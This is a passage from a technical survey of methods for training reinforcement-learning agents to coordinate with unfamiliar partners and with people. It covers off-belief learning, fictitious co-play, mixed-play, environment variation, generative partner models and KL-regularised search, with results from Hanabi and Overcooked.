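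The next table gives the average scores in the two-player game. Rank Bot is an other-play agent that signals playable cards mainly by hinting their rank. Color Bot does so by hinting their colour, because the researchers gave it extra reward for colour hints early in training.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
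| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

At level 1, a pair can score nearly 21 points without any conventions. In more than 60% of its plays, the agent knew both the colour and the rank of the card. In about another 28% it knew only the rank, but inspection showed that those cards were safe to play whatever their colour. Cross-play scores almost equal self-play scores at every level, as the uniqueness proof predicts. With three players, other-play drops to 17.36 in cross-play, while level 4 still scores 23.02.

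The results with the two bots are less favourable to both methods. Other-play scores high with Rank Bot because Rank Bot is one of the five other-play agents and shares their conventions. Its score with Color Bot is a fifth as high. Off-belief agents do much better than other-play with Color Bot but worse with Rank Bot, and from level 2 to level 4 they improve with Color Bot and decline with Rank Bot. The higher-level agents are settling into their own conventions, which happen to rely on colour. Lucas and Allen object that although all off-belief agents converge on one policy, nothing guarantees that it works with partners that use a different one, and agents trained by other algorithms are unlikely to have found it.

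Off-belief learning can also miss a coordination point that other-play finds. One example is a lever game with nine levers that pay 1 and one that pays 0.9, in which the players choose in turn without seeing each other's choice. The second player assumes that the first chose at random among all ten levers. Each better lever is therefore worth 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever is worth 0.09, so with a low temperature the second player picks one of the better nine at random. The first player expects this and does the same, so they match one time in nine. Higher levels don't change this, because players at each level still believe that their partners avoid the 0.9 lever. Muglich and colleagues report a similar failure in the game with three levers and two rounds. Discouraging private meanings helps when the difficulty is interpreting a partner's moves, but not when two people only have to pick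 the same thing.

### K-level training

Off-belief learning resembles k-level reasoning, a model from behavioural economics in which a level-0 player moves at random and each higher level is a best response to the one below. The two differ in how they treat the partner's future moves. A level-1 player in k-level reasoning expects its partner to keep moving at random, so it has little reason to tell the partner anything. In the cat-and-dog game, off-belief agents learned to show Bob the animal at level 1, and agents from all ten runs worked together. Agents trained as best responses to the lower levels left the game for a small fixed reward at level 1, then switched directly to arbitrary light codes.

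The other-play researchers had tried k-level training in Hanabi and given up, because their cross-play scores swung between about 7 and 2 from one level to the next and showed no sign of catching up. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) made it work with an engineering change, training all the levels at the same time instead of one after another. With five levels, this raised the top level's cross-play score from 17.17 to 22.14 and took a fifth of the time. Another agent, trained alongside the five levels as a best response to all of them, scored 23.29.

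When levels are trained one after another, each agent learns the exact habits of a partner that has finished training. Level-5 agents averaged 22.77 with the level-4 agent from their own run and 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. They lost all their lives in 0.4% of games with their own run's agent and in about 20% with agents from other runs, though the second rate varied greatly between runs. When the levels were trained simultaneously, that rate was only 0.6%.

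Cui and colleagues explain that a partner who is still learning starts out nearly random and keeps changing. The agent one level above it therefore meets more situations and cannot rely on any one private meaning for long, so it relies on the literal content of hints. The method needs neither a list of symmetries nor a special simulator. Its random starting point still limits it, and Hu and colleagues note that k-level training would also fail in the lever game.

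### Matching hints to what they resemble

Sometimes a signal resembles what it stands for. A customer who shares no language with a shopkeeper can hold up two fingers to ask for two baskets. In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out that most agents cannot use such resemblances, because their networks treat actions as outputs with no features.

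One test of this is a guessing game. Each of two players has five cards marked with a number and a letter, and both players can see all ten. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one card from its own hand. People tend to show the card most similar to the target. Agents with standard networks guessed right about 85% of the time with their own partners and 27% of the time with strangers, which is no better than chance. Other-play reached only 35%. Off-belief learning stayed at chance even in self-play, because it uses only the literal content of an action, and showing a card reveals no new fact about the target.

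Ma and colleagues then used a network that takes in the features of each possible action together with the rest of the scene. Its agents averaged 37% in cross-play, but they fell into two clear groups. Agents in one group matched similar cards and scored 77% with each other, while those in the other matched dissimilar cards and scored 71%. Pairs from different groups almost always failed. The network design had cut a huge number of possible codes down to two, but which one an agent learned was still down to chance.

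The agents that matched similar cards also worked by elimination. If the hinter could have pointed to one card with an exact match but showed an unrelated card instead, the agents guessed the other card, as a person would. In a test with hints from ten university students, these agents guessed right 77% of the time, compared with 75% for other students. Ma and colleagues trained the agents without human data, but they tested only the group that matches similar cards, and choosing that group took some knowledge of people.

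### Why literal play might suit people

None of these objectives involves humans, so any success with people needs an explanation. Hu and colleagues offer one in the off-belief learning paper. Two strangers may disagree about what a green hint implies, but both know that it picks out green cards. An agent that relies only on this shared knowledge makes no assumption that its human partner could violate. Experiments in economics also suggest that people usually reason only a few steps about what others are thinking, and fewer when they expect an inexperienced partner. If so, a level-1 or level-2 agent would reason more like a newcomer than would a self-play agent whose signals depend on long chains of inference.

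Experienced players, however, do not play literally. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measured how far players depart from literal play. For every card played, the researchers calculated the exact chance of failure given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, then subtracted the actual failure rate. They called the difference the convention gap, which is positive when players succeed more often than literal information can explain. The gap was 1.6 percentage points for level-1 off-belief agents, 21.7 for level 5 and 26.2 for people on the website hanab.live.

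Level 5 averaged 24.16 points per game and the people averaged 18.52, so the gap does not measure skill. It is also not conclusive evidence of convention, because a partner who tends to hint playable cards will produce a gap too. Relying on that tendency still requires an inference about the partner, which level 1 is designed to avoid.

Fukushima and Puphal also measured the gap in each situation. Excluding situations where people exceeded every level, level 1 differed from people by an average of 15.9 points and level 2 by only 4.1. Higher levels were not significantly closer than level 2. So one round of inference about a sensible partner, with no human data, brings an agent close to much of what these players do. This is the best support in these results for the idea that the methods capture something people share.

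The largest remaining difference involves hints that point to one card but are meant to get the partner to play another. After a colour hint to a different card, people's plays beat the literal prediction by 61 points, compared with 14 for level 5, and people made such plays about nine times as often. No level learned to use these hints as people do. The players on hanab.live had more than the rules to learn from, since their community publishes and teaches its conventions. A casual player may know none of these conventions and find a literal partner easier to follow than an expert would.

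People can also form a convention during a game, for example by noticing that a partner's last three colour hints all meant "play". Hu and colleagues acknowledge that off-belief learning does not capture this. Its agents interpret every hint through beliefs fixed in training, so they interpret the fourth hint the same way as the first.

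## Training with varied partners and environments

An agent can learn to recognise a partner's habits during the game, provided it has practised with partners whose habits differ. The usual recipe has two stages. Researchers first build a pool of partners, often by running self-play many times. They then freeze the pool, so that its members stop learning, and train one new agent to do well with all of them. If the pool holds the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$, the new agent $\pi$ maximises its average score

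$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi,\pi_i).$$

The agent isn't told which partner it has and must work this out from the partner's moves. Suppose two players each pull one of two levers in each of ten rounds, see each other's choice after every round and score 1 point each time they match. Half the partners in the pool always pull left and the other half always pull right. The agent has to guess in the first round but can copy its partner from then on, so it averages 9.5 points. With only one round, it would average 0.5 because it couldn't see any of its partner's choices before making its own.

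### Fictitious co-play

The best-known version of this approach is fictitious co-play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 self-play agents for Overcooked that differed only in their random seeds. From each run they kept three checkpoints, or saved copies: the untrained network, the version that had reached half its final reward, and the finished agent. Agents trained from different seeds learn different conventions, such as which way to walk around a ring-shaped kitchen, and the checkpoints add different levels of skill without extra training.

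Weak training partners matter because many people are new to the game. A fully trained self-play agent does its share of the work promptly, so an agent that has practised only with such partners can learn to wait for help that a beginner never gives. A half-trained partner does some jobs and neglects others, so an agent training with it scores higher if it checks what still needs doing.

The table shows how many soups each version delivered in a 540-timestep game, averaged over the five kitchens. None of the test partners had been in the training pool.

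| Training pool | With a human proxy | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three checkpoints | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| All three checkpoints, several network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished agents only, several network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

An agent trained with a pool from only four training runs, with three checkpoints each, scored 8.4 soups with the proxy, so twelve partners of mixed skill were much better practice than 32 experts. Increasing the number of runs from 32 to 128 raised the score only from 10.6 to 10.8. The benefit of mixed skill fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that most failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar positions, because a weak partner leaves the kitchen in states that two experts never produce.

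### A test with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with agents trained by different methods, in random order. After every second game, participants compared their last two partners on a five-point scale. They earned 10 cents per soup, and the average bonus was $6.74, or about 3.4 soups per game across all agents.

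People delivered more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with a self-play agent (t(1707) = 12.3), an agent trained in a population of 32 agents that learned together (t = 8.2), or an agent trained with a human clone (t = 7.8). All three differences were significant at p < 0.001. Removing the early checkpoints again greatly reduced performance (t(797) = 14.4).

Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to every other agent, though only narrowly to the clone-trained one (p = 0.047). They clearly preferred the clone-trained agent to the population-trained one (p = 0.003) even though the two delivered about the same number of soups, so a team's score doesn't measure everything people notice in a partner.

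Part of the advantage may come from flexibility. In kitchens with two pots, the fictitious co-play agent split its use of them about 55 to 45, close to the human split of 57 to 43. The other agents strongly favoured one pot, a pattern that Carroll and colleagues had seen in their self-play agents.

The agent trained with a clone of human players was a weak baseline, however. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen, fewer than Carroll and colleagues had, and used half of that data to build the clone. The study shows that training with varied partners can work better than training with a clone built from a small amount of human data. It leaves open whether adding human data to varied partners would help further, and Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two.

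### Different moves, same convention

Training partners with different random seeds does not guarantee that they differ in ways that matter. For example, three teams in a roomy kitchen might each deliver ten soups. In team A, the first cook fetches onions and the second serves the soup. Team B divides the work the same way, but its cooks take different routes from team A's. In team C, the two jobs are swapped.

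A cook from A and a cook from B still deliver ten soups together, but a cook from A and one from C deliver none, because either both fetch onions or both wait to serve. Yet A and B score as very different on a measure that compares actions square by square, since their cooks keep turning different ways.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) therefore measures the difference between two teams by the points they lose when they swap partners. In this example, B loses nothing when it swaps partners with A, while C loses all ten soups. B is therefore redundant in a pool that already contains A, but adding C prepares the new agent for a different division of labour.

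They justify this with an inequality. Let $S(D)$ be the average score that the partners an agent may meet would get with the best-matching member of pool $D$. If a new policy $\pi_n$ joins the pool, then

$$S(D_n) \ge S(D_{n-1}) + p(\pi_n)\Big(J(\pi_n,\pi_n) - \max_{\pi^*\in D_{n-1}} J(\pi_n,\pi^*)\Big).$$

Here $p(\pi_n)$ is the probability of meeting someone who plays like $\pi_n$. The bracketed term is large when the policy plays well with a copy of itself and badly with every existing member. The method trains new members one at a time to make this term large.

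### Sabotage and mixed-play

This objective has a loophole, because an agent can keep an existing strategy and still score badly with the other members if it detects them and then stops cooperating. Sarkar and colleagues call the detection step a handshake. For example, one cook puts a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. Its own training partner picks the plate up, but any other partner leaves it there, and the cook then ruins the game. The handshake barely lowers the self-play score. But such an agent is useless as a practice partner, because no person plays like that and $p(\pi_n)$ is close to zero.

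Mixed-play closes the loophole. Each practice game of this kind begins with a stretch of random length in which the players' actions come sometimes from self-play and sometimes from play with another pool member. Then, without notice, the agent and its own copy take over and collect the normal reward. A cook that finds its plate untouched may now be about to play with its copy, so sabotage costs it points. The complete loss, which training minimises, is

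$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_n) = -J(\pi_n,\pi_n) + \alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*) - \beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the most compatible existing member, $J_M$ is the score in the second part of the mixed games, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

The researchers tried different values of $\beta$ in a game played on a line of five squares. Both players move at once and score by landing on the same square. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed-play, a player stepped off the line in 16% of games with a partner using the earlier convention. With $\beta=0.5$, nobody did, and the new pair reached a perfect self-play score. With $\beta=1$, the new convention repeated the earlier one in 24% of games, so too much mixed-play makes the conventions less varied.

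For Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues trained a final agent by self-play while also having it imitate the pool's members. They tested it with 25 people in the Coordination Ring layout. Teams averaged 3.68 with this agent, 2.48 with one whose pool lacked mixed-play, 2.24 with one whose pool differed only in its actions, and 2.08 with a self-play agent. Teams with an expert human partner averaged 3.25, significantly less than 3.68 (p = 0.045). The test did not include fictitious co-play, so it cannot show whether partners with incompatible conventions are better for training than partners of mixed skill.

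### Partners with other goals

Every partner so far was trained to maximise the score. A person may have other preferences, such as carrying onions and leaving the dishes to someone else even when that is slower. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, build such preferences into the pool. They give each partner a hidden reward of the form

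$$r_w = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k,$$

where $\phi_k$ records an event, such as picking up a dish, and the weight $w_k$ sets how much the partner gains or loses from it. Each set of weights produces a partner with its own habits. The researchers keep a varied selection and train the final agent, which receives only the ordinary reward, with all of them. In their tests with people, this agent scored higher than the alternatives and people rated it the most helpful. Sarkar and colleagues object that methods of this kind need a designer to specify which rewards to try, which may be impractical in a complicated environment.

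*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, from May 2026, describes a way to get odd partners without a list of events. It penalises partners for coming near randomly chosen situations, so they have to find another way to do the job. The partner's reward is

$$\tilde r = r - \alpha\sum_{\tilde s}\frac{1}{\lVert s-\tilde s\rVert+\epsilon},$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $s$ is the situation just reached, each $\tilde s$ is a blocked situation, $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the blocked situation lies on the partner's usual route, the partner learns a detour. As training goes on, the method chooses fewer situations that are essential to the task, such as picking up an ingredient. The main agent plays half its games with its own copy and half with blocked partners, and it never sees what is blocked.

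The gain is largest in a game where four players start together and must spread out to four different goals. Fictitious co-play agents scored 987 with copies of themselves and 236 with strangers, while state-blocking agents scored 982 and 957. The fictitious co-play pool came from ten training runs. There are 24 ways to assign the players to the goals, so if each run settled on one at random, ten runs would cover only about 35% of them on average.

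The researchers also had 40 people play a one-minute game with each of seven agents in each of five kitchens, for 35 games per person. Teams delivered an average of 2.9 soups with the state-blocking agent, 1.4 with fictitious co-play and 1.2 with self-play. E3T had the second-highest average, at 2.6. This method trains an agent to predict its partner's next action and pairs the agent during training with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random.

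State-blocking agents also use both of E3T's devices, so the comparison with E3T is the best guide to what blocking itself adds. With human partners, the gain was 0.3 soups, or about 12%. Blocking seemed far more valuable when programs played with each other. The average cross-play score over the same five kitchens was 279 for state blocking and 126 for E3T, which greatly overstated how much people would benefit.

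The comparison with the other methods is less reliable, because the researchers tuned the penalty settings separately for each kitchen and some of the other methods' agents look poorly trained. In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, ordinary self-play agents scored 499 with unfamiliar partners, while agents from maximum entropy population training, which adds a reward for varied actions across the pool, scored 64. The fictitious co-play pool had 30 partners, compared with 96 in the original work.

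### Varying the kitchen

Researchers can also vary the environment instead of the partner. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025), an agent trains only with a copy of itself, but in a different environment each time.

A small grid game shows why varying the environment can help agents coordinate with strangers. Two agents, red and blue, start on opposite sides and score when they stand on different green squares. If the grid is fixed, one self-play run can settle on "red goes up, blue goes down", and another may settle on the reverse. If the squares and starting positions change every game, neither rule works for long, so each agent has to consider where the squares are and where the other player is going.

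Jha and colleagues tested agents trained this way on a grid the agents had never seen, with partners from other training runs. The agents earned 93.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 95.5% for a player that always responds perfectly. Self-play and fictitious co-play agents did significantly worse, even though they had trained on that grid.

Varying the environment during training doesn't remove every arbitrary choice. When the researchers added two pink squares, so that a pair could score on either colour, the cross-environment agents' score with unfamiliar partners fell to 0.404. They still did better than agents trained with fictitious co-play (0.251) or self-play (0.083).

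For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places the onions, plates, pots and serving areas at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It leaves out the standard arrangements, which the researchers kept for testing, so agents had seen the test kitchens' walls in training but not their arrangements.

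Eighty people then played with the agents, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. Although the cross-environment agents had not trained in the test kitchens, they scored higher than the fictitious co-play agents, which had (p < 0.001). E3T had also trained there and scored higher still.

However, people rated the cross-environment agents as the most adaptable and the least frustrating, and collided with them least. A version with some extra practice in the test kitchen also had significantly better ratings than E3T (p < 0.01). Jha and colleagues suggest that their agents give way so readily that they follow people into poor plans. If so, the agents scored lower partly because they were considerate partners.

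### Varying both

In the first attempt to vary partners and environments together, Jha and colleagues added E3T's noisy partners to their changing kitchens. The average score with unfamiliar partners in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspect that the combination needs larger networks and longer training.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, successfully combined varied partners with varied environments by using a pool of trained partners. They first trained several agents by self-play across generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late checkpoints of six of them. They then trained a new agent with this pool, again across changing kitchens. The new agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner's action and understands how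 the kitchen works.

In a foraging game that works like the lever game on a grid, two agents score only if they both stop at the same one of two goals. Agents trained only on varied environments coped well with new goal positions, but when the partner was also new, they earned about half as much reward as agents that had also trained with a pool of partners. Practice with partners who make different choices can teach an agent to watch its partner and follow, which it does not learn from changes in goal position alone.

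Zhang and colleagues tested six agents with 73 people, each assigned to one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Every participant played one game of 200 timesteps with each agent. The new agent scored significantly higher than each of the other five, which included fictitious co-play, Sarkar and colleagues' mixed-play method and cross-environment training alone. Unlike the four agents trained in a single kitchen, it had not practised in the test kitchens. Participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

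The study did not include E3T, which had outscored cross-environment agents when playing with people in the earlier study. The new agent differs from plain cross-environment training in both the pool and the prediction task, but participants did not play with a version that had only one of them. Removing the prediction task lowered cross-play scores, so the pool may not explain all of the new agent's improvement.

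Zhang and colleagues also measured how differently the members of each pool act in the same situations, with 0 meaning that they act identically. Their own pool averaged 0.299, the lowest of the four they compared, but the agent trained with it did best with people. The mixed-play pool averaged 0.429. The changing kitchens may explain the agent's success, but the result also fits Sarkar and colleagues' argument that counting different actions is a poor way to judge a pool. In Forced Coordination, the pool from maximum entropy training contained two nearly identical members (0.005), even though that training rewards variety.

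The trained agent picks up information about its partner's skill. A simple classifier could predict from the agent's internal activity whether the partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint, and the classifier's accuracy improved during the game. The agent also acts on this information. In one position in Coordination Ring, it puts its onion in the nearest pot when the partner is skilled. When the partner is weak, it tends to go to a pot that needs one more onion, which gets at least one soup cooking.

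With human partners, the classifier's estimates loosely matched people's self-reported experience, and the agent predicted their movements better than chance. The agent therefore has a crude model of humans, although it trained without human data.

### Driving without human data

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) seems to be a stronger counterexample to the idea that self-play agents fail with people. The researchers trained a driving program entirely on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, with no human driving data. It beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including tests in recorded traffic with human drivers. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

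One policy controlled all the vehicles, but the researchers varied the vehicles and the weights in their rewards, so some drove more cautiously than others. The policy therefore trained with a varied group, much like Yu and colleagues' biased partners, rather than with identical copies as in plain self-play. The researchers also supplied the most important conventions in advance. The simulated roads had lanes with a set direction, and the reward covered behavior such as keeping to the lane and stopping at red lights. Unlike the swerving robots, the vehicles did not settle by chance on which side of the road to use.

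Misunderstandings also matter less in driving than in Hanabi, because a driver who is unsure what another will do can usually slow down, which is safe with almost any partner. When a program is tested against replayed recordings of human drivers, the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the program does. Such a test can show that the program copes with human behaviour, but not that people could read its intentions and respond.

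The result shows that an agent can act competently among people without human data. It is much weaker evidence that self-play will find human conventions, because the designers had already provided the most important ones.

### What a pool can cover

Training teaches an agent little about partners unlike any in its pool. In the ten-pull lever game, the new agent learned to copy its partner's last pull because every pool member always used the same lever. With a person who alternates between left and right, this agent misses on every pull after the first and averages 0.5 points, while pulling at random would average 5. An agent that repeated its partner's first pull would average 4.5 with this person, but training doesn't favour either rule because both do equally well with the pool.

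Hanabi has too many possible conventions for a pool of training partners to cover easily. Even one simple type of code, which matches colour hints to card positions, has 120 versions. If each of 32 training runs settled on one of these at random, the pool would include a stranger's code only about 23% of the time.

Sarkar and colleagues checked how well their eight Overcooked conventions matched the 25 people in their study. They trained a classifier to predict which convention best fitted each situation the agent met. It assigned 2,349 of 5,000 situations to one convention with a probability above 50%. Of these, half went to the first convention (ordinary self-play), a quarter to the third and 15% to the eighth. Three conventions matched almost none. The remaining 2,651 situations are ambiguous, because several conventions may lead to the same action there, or the person may have been doing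 something that none of them includes. No participant followed a single convention throughout. The pool therefore captured real differences between people, but some of the training went into ways of playing that people hardly used.

Partners trained to maximise reward are also unskilled in a different way from human beginners. An untrained network acts without purpose, whereas a human beginner has read the instructions and knows that soup has to reach the serving area. Strouse and colleagues found that people spend much of the game standing still, which fully trained self-play agents rarely do. Training with early checkpoints, which are copies of a partner saved early in its training, can teach an agent to cope with a partner who contributes little, but these copies don't behave much like a person who is thinking about what to do next.

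A frozen pool, like a model trained to imitate humans, also gives the agent no practice with partners who learn from it. Two people trying to accommodate each other can both step aside in the same direction, and a pool of partners that don't yield offers little practice at resolving that.

Covering the range of possible partners is even harder with larger teams. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that training should combine partner variety with a signal for good teamwork. In their method, agents in the partner pool earn extra reward for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. The final agent earns extra reward when its team's play begins to resemble that of the pool's stronger teams.

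They tested this agent with 30 people, 10 of whom played with it individually and 20 in pairs. In a three-player version of Forced Coordination, pairs scored 479 with it, compared with 435 with an agent from maximum entropy training (p = 0.035). When one person played with one agent, the significant gains came in a kitchen that works like an assembly line, where teams scored 251 with this agent and 217 with the maximum entropy agent (p = 0.039). The size of these gains is uncertain because each condition had only ten teams.

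Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that a learned pool may lack the cooperative behaviour that people prefer, and steering towards the pool's best teams cannot add it. In the three-player version of the assembly-line kitchen, all their trained agents scored below a simple hand-written routine.

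## Adding human data to self-play

Every partner in a trained pool learned from rewards, so the pool can lack ways of playing that people use. Recorded human play can supply them. Carroll and colleagues used recordings to build a clone of human players as a practice partner, but a clone needs enough data to act sensibly in every situation it meets. Other methods learn mostly through self-play and use human data to pick out the right convention, to generate varied partners, or to keep the agent's play close to people's.

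### Choosing a convention from a few observations

A driver who arrives in a foreign country can learn which side of the road to use by watching a few cars. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, apply the same idea to agents. Their agent trains in simulation with other learning agents, but it also receives a small set $\mathcal{D}$ of situations and the actions that members of the group it will join took in them. Each agent $i$ maximises

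$$J_i(\pi) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}_i} \log \pi_i(a\mid s),$$

where $J_i$ is its reward in self-play and the sum increases as its policy makes the observed actions more likely. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the observations count.

The two-lever game shows how little data this can take. If an agent and its copy each pull left with probability $p$, one observation of somebody pulling left adds $\lambda \log p$ to the objective, and the slope that drives learning becomes

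$$(1-p)\big[\,2p(2p-1)+\lambda\,\big].$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, every policy that starts above about 0.44 moves towards the left lever, instead of only those that start above 0.5. The term $2p(2p-1)$ never falls below $-1/4$, so if $\lambda$ is greater than $1/4$, every starting point leads to the left lever.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a related result for a simpler learning rule, in which two players take turns switching to a best response. They change the starting policies to agree with the observations. The result covers games in which each player has more reason to follow a convention the more closely the other follows it. In these games, changing the starting policies never makes the group's convention harder to reach, and a suitable observation makes it reachable from more starting points. A follow-up, *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), states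 more broadly that starting from such data can only help, but the proof depends on this property.

Forcing agreement with the data throughout training can create false solutions. Suppose five players each choose A or B and score a point for every other player who makes the same choice. The only stable outcomes are everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B. If one player must always choose A to match the data, the other four can settle on B, although the fifth would gain by joining them. Reducing $\lambda$ to zero during training avoids this, though keeping it constant caused no visible trouble in the experiments.

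In the first experiment, ten agents drove around a grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting another car. Twenty ordinary self-play runs produced two conventions, driving on the left and on the right. A new agent then joined nine drivers who already shared a convention. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten drivers, were enough for it to learn which side of the road to drive on, but far too few to train a competent driver by behavioural cloning.

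In the second experiment, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, which has to go there. There are $20\times19\times18=6{,}840$ ways to give the landmarks different symbols. Cloning worked for the speaker, which needs only three symbols, but failed badly for the listener, which also has to navigate to the landmark. Self-play with a fairly small number of observations succeeded for the listener.

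Adding observations to self-play can lead agents to a convention that self-play alone almost never finds. In a version of the Stag Hunt, two players each score 5 if they step on a stag together, and either can score 1 alone by stepping on a plant. A player who goes for the stag scores nothing unless the partner does too, and agents trained by self-play alone did not learn to hunt in any run. With a moderate number of observations of hunters, agents often did learn to hunt, and they then scored more than self-play agents do with their own training partners.

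All the test partners were trained agents that followed one stable convention. The researchers had to train some of them with altered rewards to get any hunters. The method assumes such a convention exists, but people who play Hanabi online follow several, so a few observations drawn from different players could contradict each other.

### Generating partners from recorded games

A single clone reproduces only some of the variety in its recordings. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, instead fit a model that can produce many different partners. Their method, GAMMA, uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder summarises a recorded game as a list of 16 numbers, $z$, that describes how the player behaved. The decoder takes $z$ and the game so far, $h_t$, and predicts the player's next action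 $a_t$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid \text{game})}\Big[\sum_t \log p(a_t\mid z,h_t)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid \text{game})\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the encoder's output $q$ close to a standard bell curve, so that a $z$ drawn at random from the curve should also give a sensible partner. A new agent then trains by PPO, with a new partner drawn for every game. Values of $z$ between those of recorded players produce partners that appear in no recording.

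The model can learn from human games, from games between simulated partners, or from both. The researchers had only 15 human games for the Counter Circuit kitchen and 38 shorter ones for a new kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter. In the new kitchen, cooks can make onion or tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. For the combined version, the researchers first fitted the model to 100,000 simulated games and then adjusted it to the human recordings. They drew $z$ from a bell curve centred on the average of the human games instead of zero.

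Eighty people recruited online played one-minute games with the agents. The table gives the average team scores.

| Practice partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play pool | 26 | 34 |
| Model fitted to that pool | 58 | 65 |
| Maximum entropy pool | 76 | 64 |
| Model fitted to that pool | 81 | 88 |
| Human clone | 54 | 85 |
| Model fitted to human games | 60 | 78 |
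| Model fitted to the maximum entropy pool and human games | 91 | 93 |

The combined agent had the highest average in both kitchens. Its lead over the agent trained with a human clone was large in Counter Circuit but not significant in the new kitchen (p = 0.43). The clone was a much better practice partner here than in Strouse and colleagues' study, where fictitious co-play easily beat training with a clone. However, the fictitious co-play pool had 24 members in this test and 96 in the original.

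The combined agent outscores the one whose model had only the maximum entropy pool by 10 points in Counter Circuit (nearly three standard errors) and by 5 points in the new kitchen (little more than one standard error). This difference is what the human recordings add. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the generative model, which helps even without human data.

The model cannot produce strategies that are missing from its data. Sarkar and colleagues' mixed-play method never learned to use tomatoes in the new kitchen, so neither did the model fitted to its games, and people scored only 27 and 35 with the resulting agents. Adjusting the whole model to a very small human dataset can also weaken the agent. In an earlier round of tests, an agent made this way scored 34 in the new kitchen, compared with 104 when only the decoder was adjusted.

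### A penalty for leaving human play

Self-play that starts from human play drifts away from it, as the Diplomacy agents did. A penalty can oppose that drift for as long as training lasts. In piKL, the planning method from *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, each player maximises its expected score minus a penalty:

$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

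Here $\tau_i$ is the anchor policy, which is trained to imitate human players. The KL term is large when the agent often makes moves that people rarely make, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of KL divergence.

Suppose the other players' policies are fixed, and let $Q(a)$ be the expected score of move $a$. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one move to another cannot help, which requires $Q(a)-\lambda\log\big(\pi(a)/\tau(a)\big)$ to be the same for every move. Solving for $\pi$ gives

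$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'}\tau(a')\,e^{Q(a')/\lambda}}.$$

The agent starts from the human probabilities and raises those of the better moves. Suppose people choose the first of two moves 90% of the time, although it is worth 0.5 and the other is worth 0.6, so $\tau=(0.9,0.1)$ and $Q=(0.5,0.6)$. The agent chooses the first move about 89% of the time at $\lambda=1$, about 77% at $\lambda=0.1$, and less than 0.1% at $\lambda=0.01$. The two moves are equally likely at about $\lambda=0.046$.

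In a real game, $Q(a)$ depends on the other players, who are planning too, so piKL works in rounds. In each round, every player draws a move from its current policy. The program then updates $Q^t(a)$, the average score that move $a$ would have earned against the moves drawn so far. The next policy is

$$\pi^{t+1}(a)\propto\exp\left(\frac{Q^{t}(a)+\lambda\log\tau(a)}{\kappa_t+\lambda}\right),$$

where $\kappa_t$ shrinks towards zero, so the rule approaches the formula above.

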